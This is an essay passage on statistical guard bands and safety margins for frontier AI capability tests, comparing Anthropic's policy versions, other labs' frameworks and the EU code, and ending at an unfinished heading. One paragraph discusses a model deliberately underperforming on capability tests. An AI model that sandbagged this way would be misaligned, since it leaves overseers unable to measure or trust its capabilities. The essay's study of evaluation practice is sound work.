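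AISI's charts of hacking ability are more informative. They show the length of task, in hours of human work, that each model can complete 80% of the time. AISI resampled the tasks and the runs 1,000 times, and drew one band for the middle 50% of the results and another for the middle 95%. These bands account well for random error, but only at a limit of 2.5 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, its estimate for the leading models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. It now recommends reporting a curve of scores at different token limits instead of a single score. With an interval at each point, the curve would show both the random error and at least part of the elicitation error.

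## Comparing single and banded thresholds on the same test

The uncertainty budget for the practice machines mixed several kinds of error, so this section uses a simpler, invented test to show how much the decision rule matters. The test has 100 tasks that a model passes or fails independently, and a script grades them without mistakes. The developer sets the capability limit at a 50% pass rate. A model whose true pass rate is higher needs added safeguards before release.

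For a model at the limit, the standard error is 5 points. The developer is choosing between three rules:

- Single threshold: a model passes if it scores 50% or less.
- Guarded threshold: a model passes if it scores 41.8% or less, which leaves a guard band of 1.645 × 5 = 8.2 points.
- Two limits: a model passes at 41.8% or less and fails at 58.2% or more, and anything between is undecided.

### The chance of each verdict

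The table shows each rule's verdicts for models with four different true pass rates, first with 100 tasks and then with 400. With 400 tasks, the standard error halves to 2.5 points, so the guarded threshold rises to 45.9% and the two limits become 45.9% and 54.1%. Under the first two rules, every model either passes or fails.

| Tasks | True pass rate | Single threshold: passes | Guarded threshold: passes | Two limits: passes | Two limits: undecided | Two limits: fails |
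|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% | about 0 |
| 100 | 40% | 98% | 64% | 64% | 36% | about 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 100 | 55% | 16% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 74% | 26% |
| 400 | 30% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 400 | 40% | over 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 1% | about 0 |
| 400 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 400 | 55% | 2% | about 0 | about 0 | 36% | 64% |

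These figures use the normal approximation, which treats the score as continuous. A score on 100 tasks is a whole number, so a model passes the guarded rule with a score of 41 or lower. The exact chance of passing is 4.4% instead of 5% for a model at 50%, and 62% instead of 64% for a model at 40%.

All three rules handle the model at 30% well. At the 50% limit, the single threshold passes half of models and the guarded one passes one in twenty. These rates are almost the same for models slightly over the limit, so the single threshold wrongly passes about half of the models that the developer is most likely to misjudge. However, the guarded rule also wrongly fails about 36% of models at 40%, which is 10 points under the limit.

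Making the test four times as long nearly eliminates that drawback. With the single threshold, it also cuts the pass rate of a model at 55% from 16% to 2%, but it doesn't help with a model at 50%.

A guarded threshold is a single threshold set lower, so the developer could have written 41.8% into its policy as the limit and left out uncertainty. That would work until the test changed. With 400 tasks, a model truly at 45% would pass a fixed threshold of 41.8% only about 10% of the time, compared with 64% under the recalculated threshold of 45.9%. If the developer writes down the limit and the guard band separately, it can raise the threshold when the test improves without changing its judgement about what is dangerous.

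### A hidden bias

So far the only error has come from which tasks happen to be on the test. Now suppose weak elicitation also lowers every model's score by 10 points, and the developer doesn't know it. A drop of this size is plausible, since McFadyen and colleagues raised scores by nearly 12 points on two benchmarks, mostly by letting models work longer.

A model truly at 50% now scores like one at 40%. It passes the guarded 100-task rule about 64% of the time instead of 5%, because the 10-point bias is larger than the 8.2-point guard band.

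A larger test makes this worse. The table shows how often a model truly at the limit passes the guarded rule.

| Hidden loss of score | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 5 points | 26% | 64% |
| 10 points | 64% | 99% |

With 400 tasks, the guard band is 4.1 points wide, because the developer sized it for sampling error, which has halved. The bias hasn't changed, so a developer that spends its whole budget on more tasks and none on better elicitation will almost certainly pass a model at the limit.

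Using two limits doesn't help much either. The model at 50% that scores like one at 40% passes 64% of the time and lands in the undecided band the other 36%. A model at 60% that scores like one at 50% should fail, but it usually lands in the undecided band.

The guard-band formulas do not account for systematic errors that remain in the measurement. OIML states at the outset that its guide assumes measurements have already been corrected for every significant systematic effect the tester recognises. In its nandrolone example, the laboratory could check for such effects by adding known amounts of the steroid to blank samples and comparing its readings with those amounts. Testers of AI models can rarely do the same, because they rarely have a model whose true capability they know.

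The developer can still correct for an estimated elicitation shortfall, as in the uncertainty budget. Suppose the estimate is 10 points, with a standard uncertainty of 4. The combined uncertainty on 100 tasks is √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 points, and the guarded limit becomes 50 − 10 − 1.645 × 6.4, or about 29.5%. With 400 tasks it rises to 32.2%. No number of tasks can raise it above 33.4%, because the 4-point uncertainty about elicitation remains. At that stage the developer should work on elicitation instead of writing more tasks.

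This approach fails if the model itself causes the shortfall. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this point about a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. If the model can deliberately underperform on capability tests, every claim about its capability carries an error that nobody can measure. The safety case therefore relies on controls that don't depend on measured capability, such as checks on the code the model produces. These controls are a sensible replacement for the capability threshold, but they don't make the threshold itself more reliable.

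### What each mistake costs

The developer can replace the 5% behind the guarded limit with a figure from the earlier cost rule, restated here in terms of q, the probability, given the score, that the model is over the limit. With F as the cost of a false acceptance and R as the cost of a false rejection, releasing costs qF on average and holding costs (1 − q)R, so releasing is cheaper when

q < R/(R + F)

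If a model scores 45% on the 100 tasks and the developer knew nothing about it beforehand, q is about 16%. The expected loss is then 0.16F from releasing the model and 0.84R from holding it, so releasing is right only if a false acceptance is less than about five times as bad as a false rejection.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive the same rule for approving suppliers and convert each cost ratio into a number of standard errors, k. Applied to the invented test, their values give these limits:

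| F ÷ R | Highest tolerated q | k | Limit, 100 tasks | Limit, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.842 | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| 9 | 10% | 1.282 | 43.6% | 46.8% |
| 19 | 5% | 1.645 | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.326 | 38.4% | 44.2% |

A single threshold therefore implies that releasing a dangerous model is no worse than delaying a harmless one, which hardly anyone would defend in public.

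Jiang and Yang also report that, in their simulations, a guard band cuts the expected loss by more than 90% when the cost ratio is 20 or higher. That figure overstates the benefit, because they simulate a process exactly at the requirement and count every approval of it as the more serious error, although such a process is good enough by their own definition. The simulation therefore assigns no loss to the many times the guarded rule rejects the process.

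A fairer comparison includes models on both sides of the limit. Suppose F = 19R and the developer's models are always at either 40% or 55%. Under the single threshold, the average loss is 0.02R for a model at 40% and 3.0R for one at 55%. Under the guarded threshold, the losses are 0.36R and 0.07R. The guard band therefore gives a lower average loss if more than about one model in ten is at 55%. If over-limit models were rarer than that, the developer would do better with the single threshold, because the guarded threshold of 41.8% was set assuming no prior knowledge. But a developer whose models get more capable with every release can't count on over-limit models being rare.

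Someone still has to choose the ratio. Jiang and Yang suggest 20 or more for safety-critical parts in cars, aircraft and medical devices, 5 to 10 for ordinary consumer products, and about 1 for cosmetic features. In their description, the manufacturer makes the choice by weighing warranty claims and complaints against rework and delay. A manufacturer can do that fairly well because it pays for both.

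An AI developer would bear only part of the harm from a false acceptance. Suppose that harm is 99 times the harm of a needless delay, but the developer expects to bear only a tenth of it, through fines and lost customers. The developer's own ratio is then about 10, so even an honest developer will choose a limit of about 43% where the public would want 38%.

The company can also change the ratio R. Once it has promised investors a launch date, holding the model back becomes more expensive for it, and the formula then allows more risk. This is a good reason to fix R before the model exists, and to have a government or another publicly accountable body set it. Failing that, the company could at least publish R. Whoever sets R should also count what the public loses when a harmless model is late, for example when hospitals or security teams have to wait for it.

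The formula also simplifies the harm by assigning the same F to a model at 51% as to one at 90%, though the second is probably far more dangerous. If F grows with capability, q alone is not enough to decide, and the developer has to compare the expected harm with the loss from delay.

### Whether a band adds anything

There is a good argument that the undecided band adds nothing. Suppose a model scores 47% and the rule returns "undecided". The developer must still either release it or hold it. If the developer always holds undecided models, the two limits are equivalent to the guarded threshold at 41.8%. If the developer always releases them, the limits are equivalent to a single threshold at 58.2%, and a model truly at 55% would be released 74% of the time. If the developer decides case by case, there is no rule for undecided models.

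The argument is correct as long as releasing and holding are the only two actions. As the score rises, q rises too, so the expected loss from releasing steadily increases and the expected loss from holding steadily decreases. The two losses cross at a single score, and the best rule is to release below that score and hold above it.

A third action changes this. Suppose the developer can do something else, such as test further, at a cost C that is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. (For simplicity, C includes whatever mistakes follow later.) Releasing beats the third action when qF < C, and holding beats it when (1 − q)R < C. So the developer should

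- release if q < C/F
- hold if q > 1 − C/R
- take the third action in between.

A middle band exists only if C/F < 1 − C/R, or equivalently C < FR/(F + R). If a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection, the third action must be less than 95% as bad as a false rejection. The table shows some limits for the 100-task test, with R set to 1.

| F | C | Release at or below | Hold at or above |
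|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.95 | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| 19 | 0.5 | 40.3% | 50.0% |
| 19 | 0.2 | 38.5% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 41.8% | 58.2% |

In the first row, the third action is so burdensome that the band shrinks to a single point, the guarded threshold. As the third action becomes less burdensome, the band widens in both directions, and the developer becomes less willing to release on weak evidence or to abandon a model.

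The last row raises a problem for the symmetric band this comparison started with. Limits of 41.8% and 58.2% are best for a developer who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad and that declining to decide is one-twentieth as bad as either. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, explain why using Chow's rule, a standard rule for software that may decline to answer. The rule assigns a loss of 1 to every error and a loss of c to declining. The software answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and otherwise declines. They prove that for yes-or-no questions this is the same as combining two ordinary rules that weight the two errors in opposite ratios. With c = 0.05, the lower limit is the single threshold that would suit a developer who thinks a false acceptance is 19 times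 as bad as a false rejection, and the upper limit would suit one who thinks the reverse. A developer that worries more about false acceptance should therefore want an asymmetric band.

The third action may also carry a greater loss when the model is dangerous. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a more general formula, due to Yao, that allows for this. Its system decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask the person about it or refuse. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20, and refusing a clear one has a loss of 4. Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, because the robot may carry out an unsafe instruction if the person insists. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should act when the probability that the instruction is clear is above 18/19, refuse when it is below 2/5, and otherwise ask. On the 100-task test,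 the same losses would give limits of 41.9% and 51.3%, so nearly all of the band lies on the permitted side.

The robot's operator sets these penalties, which Derner describes as a preference, not an estimate. On household instructions, the system had an average loss of 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for two kinds of prompt and an unguarded robot agent. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In two new settings, its loss was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons. The system also estimates probabilities differently from the alternatives, so the results don't isolate the effect of the option to ask.

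For a cleaner estimate, suppose the developer in the invented test gives every undecided model another 300 tasks and then applies the 400-task guarded limit to the combined score. A model whose true score is 40% then wrongly fails about 1% of the time instead of 36%. It needs about 210 tasks on average, and a model at 30% hardly ever needs more than the first 100. The developer gets most of the benefit of a 400-task test but runs the extra tasks only when the first result is close.

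The banded threshold works only if an "undecided" result is not treated as a pass. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on laser sensors that detect objects, uses a similar three-way rule and warns that a "not determined" result supports no claim but can hide an exceeded limit. On the 100-task test, a model whose true score is 55% is over the limit but gets an undecided result 74% of the time. The action taken after an undecided result therefore has to be safe for a model that is over the limit. For example, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which the company might remove if the model proved to be below the threshold.

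### A benchmark that gave no verdict

Some medical AI evaluations already use three verdicts. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compare 95% intervals with fixed thresholds and label each result pass, fail or inconclusive. They prefer verdicts to bare scores, which can obscure whether a system has met its threshold.

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) gives an example of a leading model landing in the band. The benchmark has 142 questions on the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises and for whom. Before running any model, Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote down a rule for judging the best one. Models fail if the whole 95% interval for its score is below the bar, and pass if the whole interval is above it. If the interval crosses the bar, there is no verdict and the benchmark needs more questions. The bar is a lower limit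 because a high score is good here.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro scored highest of 28 models, answering 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. The interval includes the 95% threshold, so the rule produced no verdict.

The model would have failed under a single threshold. But Epstein had originally set the bar at 90% and raised it in September 2026, after seeing an earlier round of results. The same score would have passed against the original bar. Under the three-way rule, the verdict is the same with either bar because the interval crosses both. Epstein discloses the sequence, and also that a "fail" would have justified continuing the project. This is a strong argument for a band, because the verdict didn't depend on a change that suited the project, though Epstein may well have had good clinical reasons for making it.

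The band is wide, though. By Epstein's figures, any result from 126 to 135 correct is inconclusive, and a model needs at least 136 out of 137 to pass. A model that was truly right 97% of the time would pass on only about 8% of attempts. If GPT-6 Astra Pro kept scoring 92.7%, Epstein would need about 350 questions to conclude that it falls short of 95%.

The interval also does not account for mistakes in the answer key, which Epstein wrote alone and nobody has independently reviewed. If two of the answers marked correct for the leader were wrong, the verdict would change to "fail". This nearly happened with one answer in the key, on preventing repeat attacks of rheumatic fever, which followed a 2017 article that a 2020 guideline had superseded. Correcting it gave the leader one more right answer and raised the number of questions needed from about 205 to 350. More questions would not fix this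 kind of error, just as they would not fix weak elicitation.

Another weakness, which Epstein acknowledges, is that the rule sets no maximum number of questions. Somebody who keeps adding questions and checking the interval will eventually get a verdict, and each check is another chance for a wrong one. The retest on the invented test has the same flaw. A model at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on the first 100 tasks and another chance on all 400, so its total chance of passing is about 9%.

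The remedy is to set the number of looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. For two looks at 2.5% each, k is 1.96, and a model passes if it scores at most 40.2% on the first 100 tasks or at most 45.1% on all 400. A model whose true rate is at the limit then passes at most 5% of the time, and one whose true rate is 40% eventually passes about 98% of the time.

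## Margins written into developers' policies and the EU code

The guard bands on the invented test came from a formula. Developers' policies also leave room between a tested model and the capability limit, usually called a safety buffer. A buffer can serve as a guard band only if it is wide enough to cover the errors in the test. To judge that, an outsider has to know the buffer's units, which errors its designers considered, and how they set its width.

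### A sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, aimed for a buffer of a factor of six in effective compute between the point where its tests would trigger and the capability limit. The policy defines effective compute as roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in training techniques. If better algorithms let a developer use 10 units of computing power to train a model as good as one that used to take 30, the model's effective compute is 30. Anthropic planned to infer effective compute from a model's performance, for example from how well it predicts text it has not seen.

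Anthropic needed a buffer because it could not test continuously. Serious tests take time because testers usually have to fine-tune the model first (train it further on particular tasks), and a model in training keeps improving while they work. The policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue during the tests.

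Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 60 units. With a sixfold buffer, the test triggers at 10. In the worst case, testers examine a model just below 10, find nothing, and don't test again until it is just below 40. The test then triggers, and the model can keep training until it reaches 60. If effective compute grows by one unit a day, the testers have 20 days to finish.

So the width of this buffer came from the testing schedule, not from an estimate of test error. It is closer to a gauge's offset z, which leaves room for a GO gap to wear, than to the safety allowance α, which covers measurement uncertainty.

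### Why growth and test error need separate margins

The fourfold interval between tests uses up most of a sixfold buffer, leaving a factor of 1.5 to cover both the time testing takes and any mistakes the testers make. Suppose weak elicitation makes a model at 15 units perform like a fully elicited model just below 10. It passes, and the next test isn't due until 60 units, when the model is already at the limit. An elicitation error of that size is easy to make, because better elicitation can matter more than a change of model version.

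The 2023 policy handled elicitation differently, counting a model as over the limit if further training and better tools could bring it there for less than 1% of the original training cost. This set how much effort testers should make, but included no margin in case they fell short.

The problem is easier to see when both margins are in points on the test. Suppose the invented test again has its capability limit at 50%, and every fourfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score. A sixfold increase then adds 12.9 points (10 × log 6/log 4). If the developer instead tests after every doubling, and leaves the same factor of 1.5 for the testers' time, it needs a threefold buffer, or 7.9 points. The guard bands for sampling error are those worked out earlier for a 5% risk.

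| Tasks | Tests after every | Margin for growth | Guard band for test error | Highest passing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | fourfold increase | 12.9 | 8.2 | 28.9% |
| 400 | fourfold increase | 12.9 | 4.1 | 33.0% |
| 100 | doubling | 7.9 | 8.2 | 33.9% |
| 400 | doubling | 7.9 | 4.1 | 38.0% |

A sixfold buffer alone would put the passing score at 37.1%. That is 8.2 points too high for a developer with 100 tasks, because it makes no allowance for test error. Adding tasks shrinks only the guard band, and testing more often reduces only the growth between tests. A developer with one combined figure can't tell whether more tasks or more frequent tests would let it safely raise the passing score.

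Most of the growth in capability stops when training ends, although users and thieves can still improve the model with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. The margin for growth can therefore shrink at that point, while the margin for sampling error should stay the same, because that error doesn't change during training.

### How the number disappeared

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and reported several shortfalls. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the tests were "not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer".

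Three days hardly matter, but a test with an unknown buffer is like a gauge whose gap nobody has measured. It still sorts shafts, but at an unknown size. Anthropic said it had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

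Version 2 of the policy, which took effect that October, dropped the number. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict the precise buffer a model should have. It also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because quarterly deadlines had led teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

In 2023 Anthropic chose a sixfold safety buffer because it was larger than the fourfold interval between tests. The October 2024 policy oddly kept the interval but dropped the fixed buffer that had made it safe. A team could then test on schedule without knowing whether the margin below the limit was sixfold, fourfold or less.

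Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement to make a case that the model was sufficiently far from each limit. By May 2025, according to Anthropic, testers had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a limit "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". They had to leave a margin for the months after testing, when a customer might fine-tune the model or a thief might steal and improve it. They also had to forecast informally how much elicitation would improve before the next round of testing and how the model would then score. If a model was barely below a limit, the company could allow less than the usual fourfold growth before new safeguards were ready.

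These requirements covered more sources of error than the sixfold buffer had. If the testers could not show that the model was far enough below the limit, Anthropic would treat it as over the limit. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as guarded acceptance does. But guarded acceptance also requires a value for k, and the policy did not set one. After seeing the results, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the distance was sufficient.

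### What version 3 put in its place

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite also removed the "sufficiently far" test. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat and discusses whether it believes it has crossed a limit. It also has to explain why the benefits justify the risks. Any allowance for error is now part of that overall judgement and has no units or width of its own.

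The regular schedule is now set in calendar time, so it becomes looser when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's own illustration, effective compute grows ninefold a year, or threefold in six months. If that pace doubles, to 81-fold a year, effective compute grows ninefold in six months, which is more than the entire old buffer. An interval set in effective compute would shorten automatically. Anthropic partly makes up for this with extra analyses between reports, which it must do whenever it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These triggers again use the word "significantly" where the policy used to give a number.

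Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a limit, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A buffer strengthens that reason because it brings the expense forward, when the model is probably still harmless. Under version 3, admitting that a model is over a limit is less burdensome for the company, which should make its reports more candid.

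Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably, partly because no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Openness is valuable but doesn't replace a margin, because a reader of a Risk Report may learn that a model is close to a limit without being able to tell whether it is closer than the company would have allowed a year earlier.

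Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy leaves room for something like an early warning. For automated research, Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, which would trigger milder versions of the safeguards. It has not set any in the policy.

### Early-warning levels at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind built its Frontier Safety Framework around early warning. In the first edition, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised to design the tests with an adequate safety buffer but did not say how large. The buffer would have to cover more than a sixfold increase in effective compute, since a model just below the warning level could grow that much before its next test.

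The February 2025 edition gave these tests an "alert threshold", a result showing that the model may reach a capability limit before the next round of tests, and the September 2025 edition kept it. Testers can apply an alert threshold directly because it is in the same units as the test result, unlike a factor of six in effective compute. The threshold's definition covers growth in capability between tests but not errors in the test itself. Google DeepMind can lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up, but it has published no formula for the distance between the threshold and the capability limit.

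OpenAI's December 2023 draft framework set a shorter interval, calling for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 edition relies on cheap automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests a model may have reached the High or Critical level. Experts can then study the model in more depth. A screening threshold like this needs a wide guard band, because a dangerous model that scores below it may never be examined further. The framework doesn't give a rule for setting the guard band.

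In practice, OpenAI's High level gives early warning of Critical, because a model will normally reach High first. But the distance between the two levels reflects a difference in how much harm a model could do. OpenAI did not choose it to cover measurement error, so it isn't a guard band. A model close to Critical still needs a margin below Critical, even if it crossed High long ago.

### The EU code's safety margin

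The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out the duties in numbered measures.

Under Measure 4.1, a developer that signs the code defines risk tiers for each serious risk it identifies. The tiers must rest on what the model can do, although they may also take in other metrics, such as estimates of risk. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. (For risks outside a specified list, the developer can use other criteria if tiers don't suit.) The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, and has to include a safety margin when it does so. The margin must be appropriate for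 the risk and take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in

- the sources of risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment
- the assessment, such as weak elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which attackers might get around or switch off.

The first item is the margin for growth, and the second is the guard band together with the correction for elicitation. The third matters once a developer relies on safeguards to make a capable model acceptable, and Anthropic's sixfold buffer did not allow for it. This list of what can go wrong is better than anything in the companies' own early policies. But the code gives no number and no method for choosing one, and it doesn't require developers to state the three parts separately.

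The phrase about past accuracy does suggest a method. Suppose a developer retested five earlier models a few months after release, using the best elicitation then available, and their scores rose by 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 points. The average rise is 7.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the next model behaves like those five, the developer can be 95% sure that its score will rise by less than about 15 points. With only five results, k has to be 2.13 instead of 1.645, much as it had to be larger in the nandrolone example. The developer would then have evidence for a 15-point margin, even if nobody understood why elicitation improves at that rate.

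Other measures make the margin easier to check. The developer must choose and justify trigger points for lighter tests, which may depend on time, computing power, stages of development or the number of users. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, and state its assumptions. Before release, under Measure 7.2, it must give the EU's AI Office a report detailing its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. For its most capable models, it updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is less than a month away.

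These provisions could still have little effect. A template that METR wrote for companies that sign the code refers to "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty", and a company could copy that phrase without working out a margin. In a later edition of the template, METR (2025) warned that it did not consider the document state of the art and was not recommending its contents. The code also lets developers express a risk estimate as a word, such as "moderate", which makes a margin hard to check.

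Much depends on the AI Office, which receives the full reports, while the public may see only summaries. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Shortly before that date, OpenAI described how its safety work aligns with the code, according to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026).

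Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reported that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Checking whether a margin is wide enough takes more expertise than checking whether a report exists, and the office is short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The experts who led the chapter's drafting had wanted 100 in the office's AI safety unit.

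### A number or an argument

The strongest evidence for setting a numerical margin is Anthropic's October 2024 review. The company reported that it had not established a sixfold buffer in one domain, and it could identify that failure only because its policy had promised the buffer. A team that promises to keep a model "sufficiently far" from a limit is unlikely to discover later that it fell short, because no one specified the distance.

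A margin is also harder to shrink under pressure if it is set as a number in advance. Suppose a company has announced a maximum passing score of 28.9% on the invented test, and its model scores 40% a week before launch. To release the model as planned, the company would have to announce a cut in its margin from 21 points to 10. If it had promised only an appropriate margin, it could argue, and might well believe, that 10 points was appropriate.

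Anthropic's sixfold buffer in effective compute was not a measured margin, though it looked like one. To measure it, testers would have had to know how a dangerous skill grows with effective compute over a range that none of their models had yet covered. Some skills may improve suddenly. Others improve without further training, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it let models use more tokens on hacking tasks. A team could therefore keep exactly to the sixfold buffer and still have a model much closer to the limit than it thought. Numbers also go out of date. Anthropic noted in 2024 that its best tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical.

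These are good objections to that number, but they are only weak reasons to have none. The committees that wrote the gauge standards chose a figure without a complete theory of wear. They weighed the life of a gauge against the risk of oversized parts, settled on 3 micrometres for a 25 mm shaft, and put it in a table that later committees could change. The reasoning that Anthropic asked for after 2024, about headroom, elicitation and forecasts, is what a developer needs to set a figure, but Anthropic's policy never required testers to calculate one.

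A margin's units matter as much as its size. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggested spacing successive limits by a factor of 100 in risk. A company that set its upper limit at one chance in 10,000 per year would then set the lower one at one in a million. Risk is what ultimately matters, but no capability test can directly distinguish those two probabilities. The developer would have to work from test scores anyway, so it may as well state the margin in points.

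A sensible policy would therefore state a margin in points before each round of tests, with separate figures for growth and test error and a reason for each. When methods improve, the testers could change these figures with a dated note and no board meeting, provided they did so before seeing the next result and published the old figure beside the new one.

Some limits are not defined by a score, so a developer cannot set a margin in points and has to rely on argument instead. Anthropic's limit on novel weapons, for example, depends on whether a team could complete a whole process with the model's help. The developer can still commit itself in advance, as Measure 7.2 of the EU code requires, by writing down what would prove its argument wrong, such as an outside team getting the model through a step that the company's testers had judged it unable to complete.

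## Acting on a result that falls between the limits

A developer whose model lands in the undecided band can do five things besides releasing it as it is or shelving it.

| Action | Main cost | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Test further | Money, staff, and weeks or months of waiting | The doubt comes from too few tasks or too few people in the test |
| Add safeguards | Development work, computing power, and refusals of harmless requests | The danger comes from outside users, whose requests the developer can screen |
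| Restrict access | Lost customers, and the work of vetting the rest | A small, identifiable group gets most of the benefit |
| Ask outsiders to review the evidence | Time, and disclosure of confidential material | The evidence exists, but experts could read it in different ways |
| Delay release | Lost revenue, and ground lost to competitors | The developer can't undo a release, or will soon finish one of the other actions |

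Further testing and outside review produce information but protect nobody while they are under way, so the developer has to pair them with one of the other actions. METR (2026), in a post on the lessons of a laboratory trial, allows one exception. A few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the model's safeguards after release. The exception doesn't cover a company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because it can't take them back.

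### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a verdict

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not tell whether the model had crossed the limit for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. One of its tests was an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without a model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

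| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the ratio was 2.8 or lower, and expected significant additional risk if it was 5 or higher. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit to rule the danger out. It cleared only Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time.

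A guard band would justify the decisions on both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. If the ± figures are standard deviations between participants and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the Opus 4 ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6, and a guarded limit with a 5% risk of false acceptance is about 2.1. Sonnet 4 falls below that limit and Opus 4 above it. But Anthropic did not state a guarded limit in the card. If it had set the limit at 2.1 in writing beforehand, outsiders could be sure that it would have treated any other model with the same score the same way.

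Anthropic defined an undecided band for its long virology tasks. A score below 50% ruled the capability out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything between required more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the undecided band, yet Anthropic described it as remaining below the upper limit, which treats an undecided result as a pass. Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including the uplift trial, but that trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model.

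The policy then in force put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so Opus 4 had to have the stronger safeguards. Anthropic said these included classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers in real time. They also included more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One control capped how fast data could leave the company's systems, because anyone stealing the weights would have to move a very large file. Anthropic had foreseen the need for stronger safeguards when it launched its previous model. This head start mattered because, as METR points out, classifiers like these probably took teams of engineers months to build.

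Anyone who relies on safeguards to make a model acceptable when its result falls between the limits should check where those safeguards run as carefully as they check the original test score. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges with the models.

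### What a larger trial added

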